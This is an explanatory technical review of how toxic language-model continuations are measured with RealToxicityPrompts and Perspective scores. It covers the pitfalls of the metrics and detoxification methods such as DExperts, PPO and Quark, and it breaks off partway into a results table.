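# Reducing toxic language model continuations with learned correction, and the limits of toxicity scores

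## Background: toxic continuations and how they are scored

A language model is a program that continues text with words that could plausibly come next. Researchers call the text it is given the prompt and the text it adds the continuation. Continuations sometimes contain insults, threats or slurs, even when the prompt is harmless. To reduce this, researchers have tried cleaning the text the model learns from, steering its choice of words, retraining it, and passing its output to a second model, a corrector, that rewrites it. Testing these methods means judging far more continuations than people could read, so researchers rely on toxicity classifiers, models that predict whether people would call a text toxic. Most have used Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will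 stay active until 31 December 2026.

### How a language model continues a prompt

The model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text x₁ … xₙ is therefore a product, in which each factor is the probability of one token given the tokens before it:

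P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The quality of a continuation depends heavily on how the software picks each word. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tested GPT-2 Large, a model that OpenAI released that year. When they searched for the most probable text, the output fell into loops, in one case repeating the name of a Mexican university. Drawing words at random from the full vocabulary produced incoherent text instead. Each of the tens of thousands of poor candidates has a tiny probability, but together they come up often enough to ruin a passage.

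Their solution, nucleus sampling, keeps the randomness but excludes the least likely tokens. The user sets a number p, and the software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. It divides each of those probabilities by the set's total, so that they sum to 1, and draws the next token from the set. Suppose that after "She opened the" a model gives "door" a probability of 0.46, "window" 0.23, "letter" 0.23, and spreads the last 0.08 over thousands of other tokens. With p = 0.9, the software keeps only the three named words, because the top two total 0.69 and all three total 0.92. Dividing by 0.92 gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25.

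*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the standard test of toxic continuations, sampled this way with p = 0.9 and a limit of 20 tokens per continuation. Because sampling is random, a model may continue a prompt politely once and produce an insult on the tenth try, so the test used 25 continuations per prompt.

### Why a harmless opening can turn toxic

Developers train a base model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. They can then train it further to follow instructions, as they do for chatbots, often using people's judgements of which answers are better. This further training already removes a good part of the toxicity. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) ran base and instruction-following versions of the same models on toxic and non-toxic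 prompts and scored the output with Perspective. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the toxicity probability they report on non-toxic prompts was 20.33% for the base version and 2.58% for the instruction-following one. On toxic prompts it was 98.75% and 62.79%. The direction of these results is more reliable than their exact size, because Zhang and colleagues describe the percentage as an average score, and an average of 98.75% is impossible if the expected maximum is 0.84, as they report for the same model and prompts.

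Research on toxic continuations still mostly uses old base models. The replication study *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, because it takes little compute to run and much earlier work had used it.

Training a base model raises the probability of whatever came next in the training text, toxic or not. *Generating Sequences by Learning to \[Self-\]Correct* (Welleck, Lu and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to a mismatch between the training goal, which is to model internet text, and what users want, which is text that is not toxic. Gehman and colleagues found harmless prompts that led every model they tested to produce toxic text. Many of these prompts ended in an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of", which on the web is often followed by toxic words.

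The figures below estimate how much toxic text the models are trained on by counting documents, or in one case sentences, that Perspective scored at 0.5 or higher. The figure for C4, a large cleaned collection of web pages, comes from the DeepMind study *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021).

| Training text | Used to train | Share counted as toxic | Reported by |
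|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's WebText | GPT-2 | 4.3% of documents | Gehman and colleagues |
| OpenWebText, a public imitation of WebText | several later models | 2.1% of documents | Gehman and colleagues |
| BookCorpus | GPT-1 | 9.1% of 100,000 sampled sentences | Gehman and colleagues |
| C4 | DeepMind's 1.4-billion-parameter test model | 0.6% of documents | Welbl and colleagues |

WebText holds about 8 million documents, so 4.3% is roughly 340,000. OpenAI collected it from links posted on Reddit and excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities, but Gehman and colleagues still traced at least 40,000 of its documents to a community that Reddit had quarantined. C4's makers removed pages containing words from a list of insults and slurs, which helps explain its low figure, though such a list also removes harmless uses of those words.

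A model's rate of toxic continuations is not proportional to the share of toxic documents in its training data. Without a prompt, GPT-2, which was trained on WebText, produced at least one toxic text in 25 tries 33% of the time, against 16% for the DeepMind model trained on C4. On harmless prompts the rates were much closer, at 48% and 44%, although C4's share of toxic documents is about a seventh of WebText's. The two models also differ in size and design, so this comparison is rough. The same DeepMind study gives better evidence that the training text matters, because otherwise identical models tended to produce less toxic text when trained on more strictly filtered versions of C4.

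Shares like these depend heavily on what counts as toxic. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used a large language model to judge text against a broader definition that also covers disinformation, illegal activity and encouragement of self-harm. They put toxic content at 2.1% to 4.1% of the web collections they examined, which included C4. That does not contradict the 0.6%, because the two studies counted different things.

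### What a toxicity score means

Research in this area now usually uses the definition in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, which describes a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Welbl and colleagues adopted this definition but warned that judgements of toxicity vary with the reader's background and the context, with sarcasm and political anger being obvious problem cases. They also warned that toxicity is only one kind of harm, since a model can repeat a stereotype over thousands of continuations without using a rude word.

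The part about leaving a discussion is also open to dispute. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a critical review of research that uses the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds led people to spend less time there, so a post that repels one reader can evidently hold another. They also object when researchers measure toxicity and then draw conclusions about hate speech. Hate speech is narrower because it attacks people for characteristics such as race or religion, whereas toxicity includes ordinary rudeness to anyone.

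A toxicity classifier takes a text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. In Google's tutorial *Get started with Perspective API*, a friendly greeting gets a low score and another comment gets 0.9. Researchers then choose a threshold, usually 0.5, and count every text above it as toxic. Texts scoring 0.49 and 0.51 therefore get different labels, although their scores are nearly the same.

Perspective's documentation, quoted in a GitHub discussion, describes the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive a text as toxic. A text that scores 0.7 is therefore not necessarily worse than one that scores 0.5. As Welbl and colleagues explain, the classifier is more certain at 0.7 than at 0.5, where its prediction is close to a coin toss. A blunt "you idiot" can score very high because almost everyone would call it rude, while a quietly worded threat may score lower because readers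 would disagree about it, even though it may frighten its target far more.

Gehman and colleagues treat the score as a probability because Jigsaw adjusted the scores to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues reply that Jigsaw did so on a data set in which half the texts were toxic, which is very different from real collections. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in a half-toxic collection, the odds are 7 to 3. In a collection where 2% of texts are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of even. The same score then implies a chance of about 4.5%, provided that toxic texts look the same in both collections and so do harmless ones. The score can still be used to rank texts, but it can't be read as the share of texts with that score that are toxic in any given collection.

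Besides the overall toxicity score, Perspective returns separate scores for attributes including insult, profanity, threat (an intention to injure someone), identity attack (hostility to someone because of who they are), sexually explicit language and severe toxicity. A text can score above 0.5 for an attribute such as threat without scoring above 0.5 overall. In OpenWebText, Gehman and colleagues found that 5.5% of documents exceeded this threshold for threat and 5.5% for identity attack, but only 2.1% for toxicity. Jigsaw defines each attribute in a sentence and, as Hartmann and colleagues complain, does not explain how the attributes relate to overall toxicity.

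### Fluency and rewards

A model could reach a perfect toxicity score by writing nonsense, or by writing "the the the". Researchers therefore report perplexity as well, which measures how unlikely a language model finds a text. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

If the model gave every token in the text a probability of one tenth, the perplexity would be 10, the same as if it chose among ten equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity usually goes with more fluent text, but only up to a point. Holtzman and colleagues found that the repetitive loops they observed had very low perplexity, and they argue that good machine text should have a perplexity close to that of human writing.

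Studies calculate perplexity on different texts, so their figures are not interchangeable. Gehman and colleagues used it to measure how well an altered model still predicts text that people wrote. GPT-2 scored 18.04 on such a test, and 18.57 after extra training on non-toxic documents. This small change suggests that the model kept its general ability. Welleck and colleagues instead measured the perplexity of the continuations themselves.

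Several of the remedies use reinforcement learning. The model writes a text, an outside procedure gives it a number called the reward, and training makes texts with higher rewards more probable. This suits a task with many acceptable continuations because nobody has to supply a correct answer. Here the reward usually comes from a toxicity classifier and falls as the toxicity score rises.

### One continuation, step by step

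In an invented example, the prompt is "My neighbour came round to talk about the fence, and". The generator, a base model, samples the continuation "he is such an idiot that I shut the door on him." The classifier gives the continuation a toxicity score of 0.85, with insult as the highest-scoring attribute. This is above the 0.5 threshold, so the continuation counts as toxic.

The corrector now receives both the prompt and the continuation and writes a new version, "he was so stubborn that I shut the door on him." The classifier returns 0.15, so the text no longer counts as toxic. Most of the sentence has survived because Welleck and colleagues train the corrector to improve the score while staying close to the first version. But "stubborn" is a different complaint from "idiot", and neither the toxicity score nor the perplexity measures this difference. If the corrector had written "he admired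 my roses", it would have done at least as well on toxicity and might have done as well on perplexity.

### Three jobs for one classifier

In the example, the classifier only grades the result. Developers can also use a classifier much earlier, when choosing training data, by scoring each document and dropping those with the highest scores. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) lists Qwen, Gemma and OLMo among the model families whose developers report doing this. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the developers of the multilingual model Apertus trained their own classifiers for nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language. That share is the same however toxic a language's web pages are overall. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes toxicity filtering as a common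 part of current practice, alongside filters for language and general quality.

The classifier can also supply the training signal between those two stages. In reinforcement learning, its score is the reward. Welleck and colleagues used it to find pairs of continuations of the same prompt in which one scored better than the other, and trained the corrector to turn the worse continuation into the better one. They then evaluated the corrector with Perspective, the same classifier they had used to find the pairs.

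Researchers often use the same classifier to reduce a model's toxicity and to measure the result, which makes the measurement less reliable. Suppose a classifier wrongly scores harmless sentences that mention gay people as toxic. Filtering with it removes those sentences from the training data, and training against it teaches the model to avoid them. The model then gets a better score from the same classifier. Hartmann and colleagues argue that errors spread through the research this way and went unnoticed because the standard itself contained them. They found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Their evidence that errors carry through from filtering to evaluation consists of this survey and individual examples, and they have not measured the size of the effect.

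Some researchers have partly avoided using the same classifier to reduce toxicity and to measure it. Welbl and colleagues filtered training data with Perspective because it matched the test most closely. But to pick a low-scoring continuation from several samples, they used another classifier, which they had trained on public comments, so that Perspective would not both choose the output and grade it.

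## How the RealToxicityPrompts test works

RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of about 100,000 English sentence openings, each with a toxicity score. Researchers have a model continue the openings and summarize the toxicity scores of its continuations in one or two figures. The meaning of those figures depends on how Gehman and colleagues chose the sentences and how many continuations the researchers sample.

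### From web sentences to prompts

The sentences come from OpenWebText. Gehman and colleagues dropped those shorter than 64 or longer than 1,024 characters and scored the rest for toxicity. Toxic sentences are rare on the web and a random sample would have contained few of them, so the researchers drew 25,000 sentences from each of four score ranges: 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1.

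The researchers then split each sentence in half by word count. For example, the invented sentence "The new minister arrived late and behaved like an idiot" gives the prompt "The new minister arrived late" and the human continuation "and behaved like an idiot". They scored each half separately for toxicity. They also removed non-English text and prompts of more than 128 words, which left 21,744 toxic prompts (scoring 0.5 or more) and 77,272 non-toxic ones. Prompts average about 12 tokens.

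A "non-toxic" prompt is the harmless first half of a sentence whose second half may well be toxic. Half of the original 100,000 full sentences scored at least 0.5 for toxicity, but only about 22,000 prompts did. Even if every sentence removed in cleaning was toxic, at least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, more than a third, must come from toxic sentences. Ordinary harmless text would probably lead a model to produce toxic text less often than these prompts do.

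Du, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran the test on GLaM, a Google language model with 1.2 trillion parameters, and found that the human continuations of low-scoring prompts were toxic fairly often. They attributed this to the sampling and to the fact that toxic words tend to come late in the sentence. As the prompts became more toxic, the human continuations became slightly less toxic, while the model's became more toxic. Du and colleagues connected the model's behavior with language models' tendency to repeat phrases from the prompt.

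### Three ways of adding up the scores

Suppose a researcher samples k continuations for each of N prompts, and sᵢⱼ is the toxicity score of continuation j of prompt i. The three common measures are:

expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

toxicity probability = (1/N) × (number of prompts for which maxⱼ sᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5)

toxic fraction = (1/(N × k)) × (number of continuations for which sᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5)

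For example, suppose a model writes four continuations for each of two prompts. The first set scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the second scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The maximums are 0.7 and 0.3, so the expected maximum toxicity is 0.5. One of the two prompts produced a toxic continuation, so the toxicity probability is 0.5. But only one of the eight continuations was toxic, so the toxic fraction is 0.125.

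Gehman and colleagues introduced the first two measures, using k = 25, and tested five base models. CTRL takes a marker that specifies the kind of text to generate, and CTRL-Wiki is CTRL with the Wikipedia marker.

| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
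| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL-Wiki | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

The models differ surprisingly little. GPT-3 has over a thousand times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 in the table, but its results are almost the same. Without a prompt, CTRL-Wiki was clearly less toxic than the others, but most of that advantage disappeared when it was given the start of a sentence to continue.

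An expected maximum of 0.51 is the average of the highest score in each batch of 25 continuations, so it does not describe a typical continuation. The highest-scoring continuation is also not necessarily the most harmful one.

### From 25 continuations to one

A toxicity probability of 0.48 sounds as if GPT-2 turned toxic about half the time. The rate for a single continuation can be far lower. If every continuation had a 3% chance of being toxic, the chance that all 25 were harmless would be 0.97²⁵, or about 0.47, and at least one would be toxic 53% of the time. In general, with a chance p per continuation,

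toxicity probability = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and working backwards,

p = 1 − (1 − toxicity probability)^(1/k)

GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts corresponds to about a 2.6% chance that any single continuation is toxic, and its 0.88 on toxic prompts corresponds to about 8%. Some remedies lower the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts to a few hundredths. A value of 0.026 corresponds to about one toxic continuation in a thousand.

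The calculation assumes that every prompt is equally risky. When prompts differ, the true average rate is higher than the calculated one. Suppose half the prompts carry no risk and the other half carry a 6% risk per continuation, for an average of 3%. The risky prompts produce at least one toxic continuation 79% of the time and the others never do, so the toxicity probability is 39%, rather than the 53% it would be if every prompt carried a 3% risk. Working backwards from 39% gives a rate of only 2%. This estimate is too low because a prompt counts once, however many of its 25 continuations are toxic. The function 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is concave in p, so by Jensen's inequality its average over the prompts cannot exceed its value at the average p.

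The calculated rate of 2.6% is therefore a lower bound. The average rate could be as high as 48%, if 48% of the prompts produced toxic text every time and the rest never did. GPT-2's result is consistent with any average in this range, and only the toxic fraction can be used to determine the actual one.

Taking the worst of 25 continuations also magnifies the effect of the classifier's mistakes. If Perspective wrongly gave one harmless continuation in a thousand a score of 0.5 or more, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of about 0.025. At that level, researchers can't use the test to tell a slightly toxic model from a harmless one and have to use human ratings.

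The problem gets worse if the maximum is taken over the whole test, because one bad output is enough to keep it high. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) report the single highest score among all their test outputs. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it fell only from 96.8% to 90.6% after their treatment, although the toxic fraction fell by about half, from 39.5% to 20.0%.

### Fluency and diversity

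A model could do well on both toxicity and perplexity by answering every prompt with the same polite, fluent sentence. Many studies therefore also measure diversity, usually with distinct-n, which is the number of different n-word sequences in a prompt's continuations divided by the total number of n-word sequences. Five copies of "I had a very nice day" contain 25 pairs of neighbouring words but only five different ones, so distinct-2 is 0.2. It would be 1 if no pair occurred twice. Random strings of words would also score close to 1, so a diversity score is of little use without a perplexity score.

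These extra measures can distinguish between methods with the same toxicity score. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared GLOSS, its own method for editing toxicity out of a model's weights, with an earlier method called ProFS. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, both lowered the average toxicity score from 0.42 to 0.23. Perplexity rose from 15.8 to 17.4 with GLOSS and to 18.8 with ProFS. A separate fluency score, on which higher is better, fell from 5.4 to 4.9 with GLOSS and to 4.2 with ProFS.

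### Why results from different papers are hard to compare

The number of samples matters a great deal, because both original measures can only rise as it grows. If each continuation has a 3% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability is 53% with 25 continuations, 26% with 10, 14% with five and 11% with four, and researchers have used all of these sample sizes. For GPT-2 without a prompt, Gehman and colleagues found an expected maximum toxicity of 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100.

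The results in "RealToxicityPrompts" do not establish which of two detoxification methods was better, because the methods were tested with different numbers of continuations per prompt. Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), which steers GPT-2 with a classifier as it writes, had a toxicity probability of 0.17 on non-toxic prompts, while GPT-2 with extra training on non-toxic documents had 0.23. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2, so the researchers sampled only 10 continuations per prompt for it, on 10,000 prompts, and 25 for the other methods. If all prompts were equally risky, PPLM's 0.17 over 10 continuations would become 0.37 over 25. If prompts differ in risk, the figure would lie somewhere between 0.17 and 0.37, a range that includes the other method's 0.23.

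Studies also differ in how long a continuation they allow. The original limit was 20 tokens, some later studies allow 48, and Du and colleagues allowed 100. A longer continuation has more chances to include an insult, but it also gives the classifier more context. Welbl and colleagues found that 20 tokens were sometimes too few for a sound judgement.

They also noticed that a fixed limit can cut a word in two. If "assembly" is cut after its first three letters, the classifier scores a vulgar word that the model was not writing. Since one high score in 25 is enough to mark a prompt as toxic, even rare cuts like this can raise the result. Welbl and colleagues repeated their tests with longer continuations, removing any unfinished sentence at the end. The overall pattern stayed much the same, so cut-off words did not explain their main findings. Trimming is still worth doing when the remaining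 toxicity rates are very low.

The choice of prompts can change the result even more. Many detoxification studies use 10,000 of the non-toxic prompts. Others use the hardest prompts, a set derived from the 1,225 for which each of the five original models produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or higher. GPT-2 was one of those models, so its toxicity probability on these prompts in the original run is 1 by construction. A newer model was not used to select the prompts, so it will tend to look less toxic than GPT-2 on them for that reason alone.

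Two studies from 2026 show how much the procedure has changed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested chat models on toxic prompts that the 2023 benchmark DecodingTrust took from RealToxicityPrompts. Duan and colleagues used a version of the hardest set and replaced Perspective with Detoxify, an open-source classifier.

| Study | Prompts | Text scored | Classifier | Measure |
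|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | all 99,016 | up to 20 tokens | Perspective | expected maximum, toxicity probability |
| Du and colleagues | 10,000 at random | up to 100 tokens | Perspective | continuation toxicity at each level of prompt toxicity |
| Kini and colleagues | 1,200 toxic | about 150 words | Perspective | average score, toxic fraction |
| Duan and colleagues | 1,199 hardest | first 10 tokens | Detoxify | toxicity score |

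The names of the measures are also unreliable. Kini and colleagues use "toxicity probability" to mean the share of all responses that score 0.5 or more, which is the toxic fraction. They report 3.19% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Zhang and colleagues, who also took toxic prompts from DecodingTrust, report 62.79% for the same model under the same name. Different definitions may explain most of that gap, since a rate of 3.19% per response would produce at least one toxic response in up to 56% of batches of 25.

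### How newer models score

On non-toxic prompts, models trained to follow instructions now do much better than GPT-2 did. Zhang and colleagues report an expected maximum toxicity of 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 0.19 for Mistral 7B Instruct, against 0.35 for both base models. Toxic prompts still often lead to toxic continuations, with Mistral 7B Instruct's toxicity probability rising from 4.67% on non-toxic prompts to 79.26% on toxic ones.

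Kini and colleagues tested somewhat newer models, including Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025. They wanted to know whether toxicity changes when developers turn an instruction-following model into a reasoning model, one that writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They scored only the final answer. These are some of the toxic fractions they found on toxic prompts with a neutral instruction to continue the text:

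| Instruction-following model | Toxic fraction | Reasoning model | Toxic fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3.2% | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12.6% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 7.0% | Qwen3 4B Thinking | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 28.3% | s1.1 7B | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 28.3% | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 21.3% | s1.1 14B | 44.8% |

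The reasoning model was more toxic in nine of the eleven comparisons and less toxic in two. The s1.1 models learned to reason by imitating worked examples. Telling them not to write anything toxic lowered their average toxicity score only slightly, from 41.9% with neutral instructions to 40.9%.

The instruction-following models also range widely, from 3% to 28%. A low figure can mean that a model continued an ugly sentence politely or that it declined to continue it, and the score does not distinguish between the two. Du and colleagues gave empty outputs a score of 0, reasoning that they could represent a chatbot refusing to respond. Some outputs mix continuation and refusal, as in an example from Zhang and colleagues where a model completed the insult in the prompt and then declined to engage with that kind of language.

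Prompts without swear words can also lead to toxic responses. Zhang, Jiang and Zou prompted four instruction-following models with ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about social groups in which the hostility is mostly implied. Perspective scored between 34% and 40% of the models' responses as toxic.

These are all fairly small open models, the newest from 2025. Results from them are weak evidence about the much stronger systems most people use at the end of 2026.

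### Other languages, and what developers report

RealToxicityPrompts contains only English prompts. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) extends the approach to 17 languages, with 425,000 naturally occurring prompts. Duan and colleagues ran recent base models on both sets, and all four in their main comparison had higher toxicity scores on the multilingual one. Qwen3 8B averaged 0.45 on the hardest English prompts and 0.61 on PolygloToxicityPrompts, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.43 and 0.64. Because these are base models, the results do not show how well instruction training carries over to other languages.

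*RTP-LX* covers 28 languages and tests a different task, recognising toxicity. People adapted its toxic prompts to each language and culture. The ten models tested were generally acceptable in accuracy, but they agreed poorly with human judges on how toxic a prompt was as a whole.

Developers seem to have largely stopped publishing toxicity results. Kini and colleagues list which tests appear in the technical reports for models including Qwen3, DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They mark none of the eight entries as covering toxicity, although five include a safety test, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests. The list is not fully reliable, because it groups GPT-4 with GPT-5, and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included a RealToxicityPrompts result.

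*TriEval* (2026), a newer procedure for testing bias, toxicity and truthfulness, argues for moving on from RealToxicityPrompts because the published results cover old models and Perspective's scores can change between versions, as researchers found when they rescored the prompts in 2023. *TriEval* uses a language model as the judge instead of Perspective.

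## Methods that filter, steer or retrain the language model

Researchers usually compare the corrector with methods that act on the language model itself. Some train the model further on less toxic text, some change its word probabilities during generation, and some use reinforcement learning to make toxic continuations rarer. The older comparisons all use GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). Most work since 2024 edits the internal calculations of somewhat larger models, often without any further training.

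### Further training on non-toxic text

The simplest remedy is to train the model further on non-toxic documents, which is called domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT). Gehman and colleagues tried this with GPT-2. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested it by scoring OpenWebText with Perspective and training GPT-2 Large on the least toxic 2% of documents (about 150,000). The toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.520 to 0.360.

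Training on non-toxic examples alone may not reduce toxicity much further. Liu and colleagues also trained a copy of GPT-2 Large on about 1.4 million online comments that no human rater had marked as toxic, and its toxicity probability was still 0.464. This may be partly because people in comment sections can quarrel without being rude.

A recent method related to DAPT keeps the toxic text but rewrites it before training. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model paraphrase hateful sentences, using a smaller model trained on the originals to identify words to suppress. They then trained GPT2-XL on the paraphrases. Its toxicity probability fell from 0.54 to 0.18 on ToxiGen prompts about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and from 0.40 to 0.19 on prompts about disability, which the rewritten text did not cover.

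The main drawback was less varied text. Distinct-2 fell by about half, from 0.43 to 0.22, so the model repeated itself far more across its 25 continuations. Perplexity also rose, from 17.53 to 21.45. The toxicity result is less convincing because Detoxify both helped select the paraphrases and scored the final model.

### Steering the choice of each word

Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM) steers the model as it generates text, without changing its weights. The model turns the text so far into hidden states, lists of numbers from which it calculates the next-token probabilities. A small classifier uses these states to estimate how toxic the text is. PPLM then calculates a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the hidden states would lower that estimate fastest. It shifts the states in that direction, recalculates the probabilities and samples a token. PPLM was so slow in Gehman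 and colleagues' test because it repeats these steps for every token.

Liu and colleagues compared PPLM with DAPT more fairly by sampling 25 continuations per prompt for both methods, though they could run PPLM on only 1,000 prompts. PPLM's toxicity probability was 0.518, almost the same as with no intervention. But they had retrained its classifier to fit GPT-2 Large, so the poor result may apply only to their version of PPLM.

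GeDi avoids gradients by using a small language model that can write in either a toxic or a non-toxic style, depending on a label. For each candidate token v, the software compares the probabilities under the two labels. If both labels are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(non-toxic | v) = P(v | non-toxic) / (P(v | non-toxic) + P(v | toxic))

Suppose the small model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.001 under the non-toxic label and 0.019 under the toxic one. Dividing the first probability by the sum of the two gives 5%. The software raises this figure to a power that sets the strength of the steering, then multiplies the main model's probability for "idiot" by the result. It repeats the calculation for every other token and rescales the products to sum to 1. The full method also accounts for the words already written.

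DExperts uses two separate models for the same purpose. Liu and colleagues trained an "expert" on the 1.4 million non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the raters had marked as toxic. Given the text so far, the new probability of a token v is

P̃(v) ∝ P(v) × (P⁺(v) / P⁻(v))^α

Here P is the main model's probability, P⁺ the expert's and P⁻ the anti-expert's. The number α sets the strength of the steering, and Liu and colleagues chose 2.

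For example, suppose that after "My boss is an" the main model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.6 and "engineer" 0.4. The expert gives "idiot" a probability of 0.05 and the anti-expert gives it 0.25. The ratio is 0.2 and its square is 0.04, so the new weight of "idiot" is 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024. If the expert gives "engineer" twice the probability that the anti-expert does, the new weight of "engineer" is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. After rescaling, "idiot" has a probability of about 1.5%.

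Before applying the formula, the software discards every token outside the main model's nucleus. The two small models therefore can't introduce a token to which the main model assigned a low probability. They also can't reduce toxicity much when all the remaining tokens are toxic.

Most of the benefit comes from the anti-expert. Replacing the expert with the unmodified main model gave a toxicity probability of 0.191, against 0.128 for the full method, and made the text less fluent. The method also works with few toxic examples, since training sets of only about 650 comments were enough to bring expected maximum toxicity down to roughly GeDi's level. The same small models reduced the toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111 on a version of GPT-3 for which OpenAI revealed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

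### Reinforcement learning with a toxicity penalty

Steering adds computation for every token. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead, so the trained model generates text at its normal speed. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2 Large with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using Perspective to give each continuation a reward between 0 for toxic and 1 for non-toxic.

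In PPO, a second network predicts the reward each continuation will receive. Training then raises the probability of continuations that earned more reward than predicted and lowers that of the others. The algorithm also limits how much one update can change the model. Lu and colleagues point out that the extra network often doubles the number of parameters to train, and that the settings can be hard to tune.

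To keep the model from giving every prompt the same bland answer, researchers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

r̃(y) = r(y) − β × log(p(y) / p₀(y))

In this formula, r(y) is the reward for continuation y, p(y) is its probability under the model in training, and p₀(y) is its probability under the original. If training has made a continuation ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3. With β = 0.1, a reward of 0.85 falls to 0.62.

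Averaged over the model's own continuations, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models:

KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(y) × log(p(y) / p₀(y))

It is zero when the models are identical and grows as they move apart. The model that maximizes the average reward minus β times this divergence has a known form:

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

The ideal result of training is a reweighted version of the original model, much as in DExperts, but with weights for whole continuations instead of single tokens. These weights depend strongly on β. Suppose two continuations were equally likely at first and have toxicity scores of 0.15 and 0.85, so their rewards differ by 0.7. With β = 0.1, the ideal model produces the less toxic one e⁷, or about 1,100, times as often as the other. With β = 1, it produces it only about twice as often. Real training only approximates this ideal.

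### Quark: sorting samples into score bands

Lu and colleagues designed Quark to get the benefit of reinforcement learning with ordinary next-token training. It uses markers that stand for toxicity scores, much like the markers that the language model CTRL uses to write in a requested style.

The software samples continuations from the language model and scores them with Perspective. It sorts them from most to least toxic and divides them into five equal bands, each with its own label. The model then trains on samples from all five bands, with the band's label in front of each prompt, so that it learns what kind of text goes with each label. Next, the software samples new continuations using the label for the least toxic band, adds them to the earlier ones, and repeats the scoring, sorting and training. After training, every prompt carries the label for the least toxic band.

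For a prompt x, a continuation y and a label r_k, training maximizes

log p(y | x, r_k) − β × Σₜ KL(p₀(· | y₍<t₎, x) ‖ p(· | y₍<t₎, x, r_k))

The left-hand term is ordinary training on labelled text. The right-hand term sums the difference between the two models' next-token probabilities at every position t. Quark calculates this difference exactly over the whole vocabulary, whereas the PPO penalty estimates it from sampled continuations. Quark also reverses the order of the two models used in the PPO penalty, so its penalty becomes large when the new model nearly rules out a token that the original used often. This helps to preserve variety.

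Unlike DAPT, Quark uses bad examples, because an insult with the worst label still teaches the model what to avoid when it is given the best label. However, the labels are relative to the rest of the pool, so a fifth of the samples would get the worst label even if all of them were harmless.

### How the older methods compare

Welleck and colleagues collected the results for GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations per prompt. The right-hand column adds the perplexities that Liu and colleagues published a year earlier.

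| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity, Welleck and colleagues | Perplexity, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 25.45 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts) | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 32.58 |
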